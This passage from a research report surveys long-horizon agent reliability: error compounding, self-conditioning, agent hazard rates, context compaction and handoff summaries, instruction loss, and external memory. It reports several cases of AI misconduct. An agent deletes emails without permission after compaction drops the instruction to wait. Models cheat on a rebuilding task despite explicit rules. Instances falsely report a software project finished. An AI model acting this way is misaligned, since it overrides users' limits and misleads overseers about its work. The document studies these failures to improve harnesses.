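In nearly all of these tests, a model answers one question about a long text that someone else has assembled, then stops. An instance that has spent six hours on a proof has written much of its context itself. That context is about one problem, its later steps build on earlier ones, and it may restate an important lemma several times. Restating the lemma resembles the recitation that helped GPT-4o, so the loss could be smaller than in a test with supplied text.

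It could also be larger, because the failed attempts in that context resemble the correct argument far more closely than whitespace does. A model's own errors can also lead it to make more errors, which a test with a single question cannot detect. The question in a needle test specifies what to look for, but an instance working on a long problem has to decide that itself. At attempt 150, nobody tells it that the answer depends on a remark in attempt 12.

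The rate of loss also varies too much across these tests to use a single figure in a calculation. When the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, Gemma 4's score fell by less than one percentage point on recall and by 32 points on GraphWalks. Eight decoys removed nearly all of Claude Opus 4.6's performance at a constant length, and moving them next to the answer restored it. A harness that resets an instance every 100,000 tokens could therefore act far too late for work that resembles tracking the cups, and needlessly early for work that mostly involves looking up facts.

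## Tests of long chains of dependent steps

In a needle test, the model gives one answer and stops, so a mistake affects only that answer. In a proof where each lemma uses the one before, a mistake at step 12 can spoil everything after it. Suppose an instance gets each step right with probability p. Its chance of completing n steps without an error is then

pⁿ

and half of all runs succeed at a length of

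n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error. That is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999, so raising per-step accuracy by 0.9 percentage points makes the chain ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude from this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

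The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout a run and that the model never corrects an error. Neither is quite true of current models. Long chains are harder than the formula predicts if p falls during a run, and easier if the model corrects some of its errors.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The researchers ran this task on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without reasoning first.

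All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant per-turn accuracy would have to be below 95.5% to produce that, which doesn't fit a near-perfect first step. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline isn't just old errors carried forward. The models could also look up numbers or add pairs almost perfectly over long runs when they had no total to maintain.

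Accuracy could fall over many turns because the context grows or because it contains the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a set in which a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, an effect of context length, while models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy fell in all of these models, including the largest.

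Sinha and colleagues use the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to make more errors once its own errors are in its context. They propose that training teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a record full of wrong sums is another wrong sum. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, so increasing model size alone wouldn't fix the problem.

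Training models to think before answering apparently keeps their earlier errors from making later ones more likely. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely text, or because the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. If the removal matters, recent Claude models may be less protected from their earlier errors, since they keep earlier reasoning in context by default.

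Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120. If per-step accuracy is constant, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

The researchers tried several other remedies:

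- **Checking the total on every turn.** This helped Gemma models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models with reasoning barely improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.
- **Taking a majority vote among parallel answers.** This helped only slightly, even with as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning used.
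- **Keeping only the latest few turns in context.** This let Gemma 3 12B continue accurately for much longer, and smaller windows worked better.

The short window's success is direct evidence that discarding history can improve a model's work. However, in this test the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past, which is rarely true in research.

Self-conditioning probably also occurs in tasks other than sums. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated records of failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text game) resembled self-conditioning. In one, an agent kept rewording the same search and paging through irrelevant results. These judgements are subjective and the failures have many possible causes, so this is much weaker evidence than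 the rewritten histories.

### What fails first

A model can lose its place in a long task while still handling each new input correctly. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separates losing one's place from mishandling an input. The model receives 400 records, one at a time, each with a short code and two numbers. It has to count the records, add the two numbers, and say when a code has appeared before. Serval ran this test 20 times on each of two computers, using Qwen3 8B without reasoning.

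On the first computer, the chance of a first error in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards. The extra errors came from codes that had last appeared at least 150 records earlier, and from false alarms, which rose from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740. The model didn't get worse at spotting codes from 5 or 40 records back. The counter had no errors in 8,000 steps. Errors in the addition rose by about a third, but the data are also consistent with no rise.

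Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the counter failed in all 20 runs on both computers. The text affected the addition far less, if at all. Adding a list of the codes seen so far reduced the errors on duplicates but also broke the counter in every run. A harness that keeps adding notes to help with one part of a task could therefore disrupt another.

Serval also changed one line of the history to make the count ten too high. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number without correcting it. When every later message stated the true count, all 20 recovered within two steps. Repeating the true count also prevented every counter error when the irrelevant text was present, but neutral text of the same length did not. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of 15 runs, 8 then counted correctly for at least five steps, but 4 of those 8 later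 went wrong again.

This suggests that a short, exact statement of where the work stands can be more useful to successive instances than a long history, but that a wrong statement may persist through every handoff. Serval's program could supply the true count, but no program has a similarly reliable list of which approaches to a proof are dead ends. The experiment also used a small model without reasoning and a very simple counter, so frontier models may well be harder to disrupt.

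### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same arithmetic to realistic work. He used data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, an agent can complete half the time. Its suite had 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need. This chance of failing next, given no failure so far, is the hazard rate. If it is constant, the success rate on a task of length t is

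S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

Ord's model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord also fitted exponential curves to the results of six agents and judged the fit about as good as that of METR's curves, which need an extra parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

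Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. They were about 50% on 1.5-hour tasks and still above 20% on 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of about 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the prediction for six hours.) Humans may be better at correcting mistakes, but METR's human data also mix people of different ability, which could also explain the slower decline.

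In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the time scale. The hazard stays constant during the task if k = 1, falls if k < 1 and rises if k > 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. Taken at face value, these estimates favour long-lived instances, since an agent that got through the first hour without failing would be less likely to fail in the second.

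But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 100 minutes on the rest, with a constant hazard on each. It completes 37% of 50-minute tasks. If the same constant hazard applied to every task, it would complete 14% of 100-minute tasks, but with the mixture it completes 25%, because it has already failed nearly all the hard tasks by 50 minutes. The hazard seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that curves of the usual kind cannot rule out a hazard that rises within tasks.

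Zhao instead compares repeated runs of the same task. Two runs of a 30-minute task contain as much work as one run of a 60-minute task, so if the hazard is constant, the chance that both short runs succeed equals the chance that the long run does. If the hazard falls during a task, the long run is more likely to succeed, because its second half is less likely to fail than a new 30-minute run. Zhao estimates that the two short runs are more likely to succeed for each of the five strongest models in an older release of METR's data.

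That suggests a rising hazard, but only if the 60-minute task is like the 30-minute one continued for longer. A task's difficulty for an agent may instead grow faster than the time a human needs for it. In METR's newer data, nine of ten strong models show the same pattern across all tasks, but none clearly does when Zhao keeps only the tasks with measured human times. We therefore can't tell from METR's data whether an agent becomes more or less reliable as it works. Sinha and colleagues' running-total task is better evidence here because its steps stay equally hard, though it is far less realistic.

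### Coherence within one stretch of reasoning

A model can also lose track of its reasoning while working on a single question. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to provoke this and tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. In one task, they tell the model that it has an apple and an orange, add irrelevant probabilities or program code, and ask how many fruits it has. In other tasks, the model has to predict students' grades from partly misleading information or solve logic puzzles with many interlocking clues.

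The researchers varied the length of reasoning either by asking for more or less of it, or by letting the model choose, collecting five answers per question and ranking them by length. On the fruit question with irrelevant mathematics, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer, in both set-ups. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, while o3's was much steadier. In the written reasoning, the model often got distracted, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distraction. Longer answers to the logic puzzles also tended to be worse when models chose the length, but when the researchers requested a length, the trend was unclear for five of the nine models.

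Distracting text seems to strongly affect whether longer reasoning goes along with better results. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the five-answer comparison on other tests. Without distractors, longer reasoning was associated with better results on some tests and worse results on others. When the context contained misleading passages, longer reasoning was associated with worse results for every model on every test.

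Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that reason for longer fail in a consistent way. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

If the correct answer is A and the model always answers B, the error is all bias. If its wrong answers change from run to run, much of the error is variance. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. On the programming tasks, it compared which software tests each attempt passed. On open-ended safety questions, which have no correct answer to measure bias against, it measured only how much the meaning of the answers varied.

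Incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although their average accuracy was similar.

This measure compares separate runs, so it cannot detect contradictions within one. Length may also be a symptom of incoherence, since a model whose reasoning has gone wrong tends to keep writing. When the researchers gave models larger reasoning budgets, incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4, which would be hard to explain if length were the main cause.

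Running parallel instances can reduce errors that vary between runs. Averaging the answers of E runs of o4-mini on science questions reduced the variance to about 1/E of that of a single run and left the bias unchanged. Averaging works for multiple-choice questions, but there is no obvious way to average half-finished proofs, and an agent often can't undo an action to try again.

### Catching errors before they spread

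Checking the work changes the compounding formula. If each step goes wrong with probability 1 − p, and a fraction r of the errors are caught and fixed before later steps use them, the effective error rate per step is (1 − p)(1 − r). At p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, half the runs succeed at 693 steps instead of 69. A second check that also catches 90% of errors would extend this another tenfold, but only if it doesn't miss the same errors as the first. Researchers have completed a task of over a million steps by splitting it into tiny parts and deciding each by vote.

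Current models repair some errors without help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents operating computers recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors in OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and from 66 of 201 in web tasks. The median recovery took two steps, but some took dozens. A small model, Qwen3 8B, did much worse in *ReflectPO* (2026), correcting about 19% of its faulty steps in tasks that required several rounds of tool use.

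At p = 0.99, these repair rates would extend the 69-step chain to 153 steps on the desktop, 103 on the web and 85 for Qwen3 8B. Repairing half of all errors helps only about as much as making half as many, so much larger gains require checks that catch nearly every error.

Long records make such checks harder. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested whether models could find the first error in records of agents' work. On the longest quarter of records, their accuracy fell by 11 to 22 percentage points. If an instance that has worked for hours is similarly bad at finding an early mistake in its own context, it should check its work as it goes rather than waiting until the end.

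The newest models still struggle when many stages depend on one another. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) had models write programs that simulate 3D scenes in which one mechanical event leads to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on sequences with 13 stages as it did on short ones. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming tool. The harness evidently matters, although this comparison doesn't show which part of it helped.

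Some errors are also much easier to check for than others. A compiler can reject a faulty line of code within seconds, and a proof checker can reject an invalid step, but neither can detect that an instance has spent six hours proving a lemma it doesn't need. In more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) found that failures of planning and memory came to dominate as tasks got longer.

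## Experiments that replace history with a summary

In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, the model didn't need its earlier turns because the latest total held all the relevant information from them. Debugging and research have no such total, so when the context is compacted, the model has to write a summary to use in its place.

### One cycle of compaction

The harness counts the tokens in context after each turn and starts compaction once they pass a threshold. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual threshold at 90% to 95% of the window. It can be far lower: *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from Anthropic to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones. Belcak and colleagues also set a higher number as a hard limit. With a threshold of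 12,000 tokens and a limit of 16,000, the model has roughly 4,000 tokens to write its summary, and the harness ends the conversation if the summary runs over.

At the threshold, the harness prompts the model to stop work and write a handoff note. Under Belcak and colleagues' instruction for programming tasks, the note must include the objective in one line, established facts with exact file paths and error messages, changes made, checks run, dead ends, and the remaining steps in order, starting with the next command. The model must separate facts from unverified ideas. If it needs a long output that was cut off, it includes a command to retrieve the missing part.

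The harness then starts a new conversation. Belcak and colleagues' harness copies the standing instructions and the user's task into it word for word, then adds the note. OpenCode, the open-source programming harness that Salle and colleagues used, copies only the standing instructions and the summary, so the new conversation includes only what the model restated of the task. Some harnesses also keep the latest turns or the files in use.

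*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that anything the summary leaves out is unavailable to the model in later steps, unless the instance can find it again elsewhere. Files on disk are unaffected, so an instance can still read the code it has written. Each time the context fills up again, the model summarises the old summary together with the new work.

### Two summaries of a debugging session

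Suppose a shop's program sometimes charges customers twice. The user asks an instance to fix this without changing the database. After an hour, the context is full and the model writes this:

> I investigated double charges in the payment code and explored several approaches, including locking. I improved the retry logic and ran the tests, most of which now pass. The next step is to fix the remaining failure.

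Everything in it is true, but it is nearly useless to an instance that has to continue the work. A better summary of the same hour would be:

> The task is to stop double charges without changing the database. They happen because retry.py resends the payment under a new ID when the bank answers slowly. It now reuses the old ID, and tests 1 and 2 pass. Test 3, which runs two retries at once, still fails. It passed when I tried locking the whole payment function, but refunds hung. The next step is to lock only the ID lookup, then rerun all three tests.

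An instance with the first summary has to find the cause again and may well try the same lock. It also has no reason to leave the database alone. Belcak and colleagues tried several ways of compacting the history and found that ordinary summaries gave too much weight to whatever came up repeatedly. The most useful summaries were briefs for the remaining work, with the task in nearly its original words, the current plan, the conditions for calling the task complete, and the facts needed for these.

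A summary can also introduce an error. In one run that Chen and colleagues describe, an agent had to remove the calls to a function from one file but keep those in another. After it finished the first file, compaction changed the task to removing the function everywhere. The agent did so and broke the code.

### Accuracy at successively lower limits

Belcak and colleagues compared full history with compaction for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks. SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) and SWE-bench Multilingual (300) consist of real software bugs. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks, and FRAMES has 824 questions whose answers combine facts from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed correctly at each context limit.

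| Tasks | Model | Full history | 48,000 tokens | 32,000 | 24,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Opus 4.5 | 70.0 | 73.6 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 68.8 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 88.8 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.5 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 64.3 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.3 | 80.0 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | Opus 4.5 | 47.2 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 50.6 | 48.3 |
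| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6 | 88.8 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| FRAMES | Opus 4.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 77.3 | 79.6 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.2 | 88.7 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 87.1 |

The other two sets test conversations with simulated customers and tool use over many turns. The researchers lowered the limits to 8,000 and 12,000 tokens on these sets, and scores changed by −1.1 to +3.3 points. Across all six sets, the change from full history ranged from −3.7 to +5.6 points for Opus 4.5 and from −3.3 to +4.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

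The gains are weak evidence that compaction improves the work. Opus 4.5's gain of 5.6 points on Terminal-Bench amounts to five tasks out of 89. On SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 48,000 tokens, the models compacted only 0.3 to 0.4 times per task on average, so most tasks ran with their full history. Scores still rose by 3.6 and 4.4 points, but chance or the changed instructions could easily explain those increases. The bug-fixing results do support the conclusion that compaction caused no large loss.

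On FRAMES, by contrast, all eight scores are lower with compaction than with full history. The losses are small, but FRAMES is the set that most resembles research. In a bug-fixing task, much of the progress is in the edited code, which survives compaction, whereas on FRAMES the agent has to remember what it found in one article while it reads the next.

Weaker models also lost more. Belcak and colleagues ran five open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, and at 16,000 tokens all of them scored lower than they did with full history. Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 68.6% to 65.0% and Step 3.7 Flash from 70.0% to 56.6%. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between compactions.

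### Reading long inputs in pieces

For tasks that come with a long text, the researchers stored the text in files instead of putting it in the context. The agent could search for a word or a number and read a passage of at most 8,000 characters around each match. Compared with putting the whole input in the context, this changed Opus 4.5's scores by −0.4 to +40.0 points across seven tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by +1.0 to +30.9 points.

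Some of the largest gains come from comparisons that are unfair to long contexts, because Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens and several of these tests include inputs of 256,000 tokens or more. A better comparison uses 100 questions about collections of real documents, which average about 100,000 tokens. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, Opus 4.5's score rose from 65% to 84%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 82% to 83%.

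These agents rarely compacted, and on most of the tests the median task needed no summary. The results therefore support looking things up but are little guide to whether summarising helps. They also fit the needle tests, in which models lost accuracy as irrelevant text accumulated around the evidence.

### One action per context

Belcak and colleagues then took compaction to its extreme, using a new instance for every action. Each instance receives the task and the current note, takes its action, sees the result, rewrites the note and stops.

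| Tasks | Model | Full history | Best compaction setting | One action per context | Median peak context, full history | Median peak context, one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Opus 4.5 | 70.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 88.8% | 82.4% | 18,000 | 7,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | Opus 4.5 | 47.2% | 52.8% | 51.8% | 27,000 | 9,000 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 88.8% | 84.3% | 17,000 | 8,000 |

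(The fourth column takes the highest of four results for each model, which flatters ordinary compaction.)

GPT-5.6 Sol lost 2.0 and 3.3 points, and Opus 4.5 lost nothing. These losses are surprisingly small for such short-lived instances, but the experiment only covered instances working one after another on the same task, not at the same time. Each new instance also starts with a repository that contains all the earlier edits, so the note does not have to describe all the work so far. Belcak and colleagues suggest training models specifically to work this way, which might remove the remaining loss.

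### Runs that last for hours

Belcak and colleagues conclude from these results that models don't need long contexts, but their tasks were too short to show this for research. With full history, the median context on the software and terminal tasks was only 17,000 to 32,000 tokens. An instance that writes 100 tokens per second produces 32,000 tokens in under six minutes. Even at the 16,000-token limit, the median software or terminal task needed only one or two compactions, whereas work that lasts for days could need hundreds.

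Belcak and colleagues also give an example in which compaction must fail. An agent uses a tool that tosses a coin and later has to report the outcome of, say, toss 412. Each toss doubles the number of possible sequences, so a summary of fixed length eventually can't distinguish them all. They propose that the harness keep a complete log and let the agent search it. That would work for the coin tosses, because the agent knows what to look for, but an instance about to repeat a failed approach doesn't know that the log contains a warning.

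Salle and colleagues tested longer tasks, giving agents up to ten hours to reproduce machine learning papers (PaperBench) or train a small language model, and six hours to rebuild a command-line program. The harness compacted the context when it reached a set threshold, which ranged from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 runs averaged 15 compactions and GPT-5.3-Codex runs averaged 28.

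The compaction threshold made no measurable difference for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more compactions. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench with a threshold of 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with 260,000 or more. These comparisons used three papers, two programs and two runs per setting, and excluded runs that produced no valid result, so they could miss a moderate effect.

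The same study tested a setup similar to Belcak and colleagues' searchable log. Before each compaction, the harness saved the full history to a file, and the summary gave the file's location. On PaperBench, this left GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 near their earlier scores but lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to about 0.24. None of the alternatives clearly beat a plain summary written by the model itself, and some did worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Deleting older reasoning before the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score by the same amount but did not lower Opus 4.6's.

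Salle and colleagues argue that such benchmarks are unusually easy for compaction because the goal never changes and nearly all progress is saved in files. For contrast, they cite earlier results in which a compacting agent built on GPT-5 scored 70.5 on a web-research test but only 0.1 on a task whose answer depends on almost every line of the input.

*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) also found losses in data analysis. In runs where the full history exceeded 60,000 tokens per request, compaction halved the number of tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 5.0). Most of the loss came from Astra, GLM, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Some agents kept fetching results that a summary had dropped. GPT-5.5 fell into such loops in 22% of runs on tasks of one to three steps and in 70% on tasks of eleven or more.

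### Summaries of summaries

Losses from repeated summaries compound like errors in a chain of steps. If a fact survives each rewriting with probability 0.95, independently of earlier rounds, it survives ten rounds with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so about four facts in ten are lost. If the next step needs five such facts, the probability that all five survive is only 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08. Raising the survival probability per round to 0.99 improves these figures to 0.90 and 0.61.

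Measured losses can be much faster. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) placed 20 unusual project rules, such as allowing seven retries instead of three, in a simulated conversation of 88 turns. After one round of compaction, 91% of the rules remained, then 62% after two rounds and 46% after three. The model continued confidently and broke the rules it had lost. Zahn and Chana had an interest in a harsh test because they propose storing facts in a database instead, and by the third round the text had shrunk to 1/31 of its original length.

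*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) reports similar losses when each round cuts the text to a sixth of its length. After three rounds, 36.8% of the tested information remained, which corresponds to a p of about 0.72. General knowledge survived best, at 62%, compared with 36% for corrections to the model's way of working and 32% for facts about particular events.

However, facts may not disappear independently. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), an agent saw ten facts once, in a file that the researchers then deleted. The first summary contained none of them. Of the 108 summaries in the run without a separate memory, 106 contained no facts and two contained all ten, after one of the agent's searches had accidentally brought them back. The next summary dropped them again. A fixed p for each fact would have produced many summaries with six or eight facts, but there were none. The model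 apparently treated the facts as one block and dropped it as irrelevant to the current work.

If this is typical, the average share of facts that survive compaction is a poor guide to the risk. A research instance might lose everything about an approach it had abandoned in the first compaction, even if it keeps every detail of its current approach through fifty.

Most of the loss from replacing history with a summary seems to come from summarizing earlier summaries. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured handoff loss, the drop in success when an instance continues from a summary instead of the full history, and found it in all six models tested. Writing each summary from the original record, rather than from the previous summary, removed most of the loss. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) offers the explanation that an error in one summary influences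 what goes into the next, while a model that can consult the record can recover a dropped detail.

Writing each summary from the full record takes more reading than updating the previous summary. Over ten stretches of 10,000 tokens, the model would read 10,000 tokens for the first summary, 20,000 for the second, and so on up to 100,000 for the tenth, or 550,000 in total. Reading only the new work and the previous summary each time takes little more than 100,000. Once the record exceeds the context window, the model has to search it for the relevant parts or summarise it in pieces.

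### Checking a summary against the next steps

After an ordinary compaction, the model's guess about what the work will need later is hard to check because the agent's next steps already depend on the summary. Slipstream, a system by Chen and colleagues, avoids this problem by letting the agent continue with its full history while a parallel process writes the summary.

By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken an average of 3.7 more steps in programming and 2.1 in web research. A second call to the model judges whether the summary contains the facts the agent used in these steps and supports the same plan. If the score is below 7 out of 10, Slipstream repairs the missing or distorted part before the agent switches to the summary.

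In one of the failures that motivated the design, an agent was looking for a first name shared by two people. It had partly confirmed Tom and still had to check Declan and Brian. The summary listed only Declan and Brian, so the agent never returned to Tom, which was the right answer. With the full history, it would have continued checking Tom next, and a judge could have noticed the gap. About 90% of the compaction failures that Chen and colleagues found were omissions like this.

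Slipstream scored higher than ordinary compaction in all twelve comparisons, by 2.6 to 8.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.3 to 4.6 points on BrowseComp, a web-research test. The largest gain, from 20.4% to 29.2%, was for Qwen3.5 9B on SWE-bench Verified with compaction at 8,000 tokens. The gain disappeared without the judge, but judges with only two or three billion parameters preserved most of it.

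In programming, the judge rejected only 5.4% to 8.5% of summaries, but this could still affect many tasks because the default compaction threshold was about a fifth of an average run. With five compactions per task and a 7% rejection rate, around 30% of tasks would have at least one summary repaired.

The experiments used two fairly small models and, for programming, thresholds of only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. They compared Slipstream with ordinary compaction, not with full history, so it is unclear how much of the total loss the check recovers. The check can also catch only errors that show up soon. Chen and colleagues found that 88% of the errors they observed in programming showed up within three steps, and all of those in web research within two. If a summary dropped a failed proof attempt that became relevant again a hundred steps later, the check would miss it.

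### Instructions that disappear

A user's instruction can go unmentioned for hours and still apply. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent had to suggest emails for deletion but wait for permission before deleting any. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it received a message to continue that did not give permission to delete, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

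Wang and colleagues then added 15 different instructions to long conversations and found that on average only 17% survived compaction. Keeping just the latest five turns preserved almost none, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the type of conversation. The hardest set joined more than a hundred separate chats into one text, so a model could reasonably think that an instruction from the first chat no longer applied. But even in uninterrupted programming runs that began with instructions people had written in real bug reports, no method kept more than 28.6%.

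Compacting earlier helps each time but has to happen more often. In conversations with tools, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the best open-weight set-up kept 36%. Ten independent rounds at 90% would leave 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, so the advantage of early compaction could vanish over a long run. (An instruction that has made it into one summary may have a better chance of making it into the next.)

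Salle and colleagues found the same problem in runs lasting several hours. The program-rebuilding task had three rules against cheating, and the models were explicitly instructed to include constraints in their summaries. On average, the first summary still omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of this increase is probably due to the mix of models, because those that compacted most often also omitted the most rules. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary and Opus 4.6 only 0.51. The omissions didn't cause the observed cheating, which began before the first compaction.

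In the same study, compaction lost 19% of 269 instructions from real programming sessions. It lost only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An instance can often infer a lost instruction about what to build from the code it has written, but code rarely shows what the instance was told not to do.

Most of this has a fairly simple remedy. Copying the original task into every new context, as Belcak and colleagues do, preserves any rules stated in the task. For instructions that arrive later, Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness attached unchanged to every summary. The list retained 90% to 95% of the instructions. On questions with two possible answers, it raised compliance from about 54%, little better than guessing,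 to between 93% and 96%.

Such a list can't preserve what the model discovers for itself. "Don't try the wide lock again" is also a prohibition, but it appears in no user message, so it is lost unless the summary includes it.

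## Experiments with memory kept outside the context window

An instance that discovers that a wide lock makes refunds hang can write this to a file at once, without waiting for the next compaction. An instance's findings can outlast its context window in two places: in stored text, and in the model's weights if a developer trains the model further on what the instance has experienced.

### Writing, finding and updating notes

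The simplest text store is a folder. Anthropic's developer page *Memory tool* describes one where Claude can ask to view, create, edit, rename and delete files, and the developer's program carries out the requests. The tool comes with an instruction for Claude to check the folder before doing anything else, record its progress, and assume that its context could be reset at any moment. Anthropic suggests using the folder alongside compaction, so that important facts are kept even if the summary leaves them out.

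An instance can read a handful of files when it starts, but a large store needs a way to find the right note. Many systems index each note by computing an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They do the same for the query and return the notes with the highest

similarity = q·d / (|q||d|)

where q and d are the embeddings of the query and the note. An older method, BM25, scores notes by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. In its guide to context engineering, Anthropic describes a third approach, in which the agent sees file names and searches the files itself. This is slower, but there is no index to go out of date. Claude Code puts a file of project instructions in context at the start and finds most other things by searching.

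When a fact changes, the instance can edit the old note or add a new one. Adding a note keeps a history of the changes, but a later search may return both versions.

### Building software in shifts

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compared an AI's work on a long software project to that of engineers who work in shifts and remember nothing of the previous shift. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of the claude.ai website over many context windows, compaction alone was not enough. The model tended to attempt the whole website at once and run out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, an instance would see that much of the site worked and report that the job was finished.

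The harness gives the first session a different job from the rest. It writes a start-up script, a progress file, and a list of more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it and all marked as failing. It also sets up Git, a program that records every version of the code. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic employees, describe what each later session does:

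1. It reads the progress file, runs the start-up script and checks that the website still works.
2. It picks one feature that is marked as failing and builds it.
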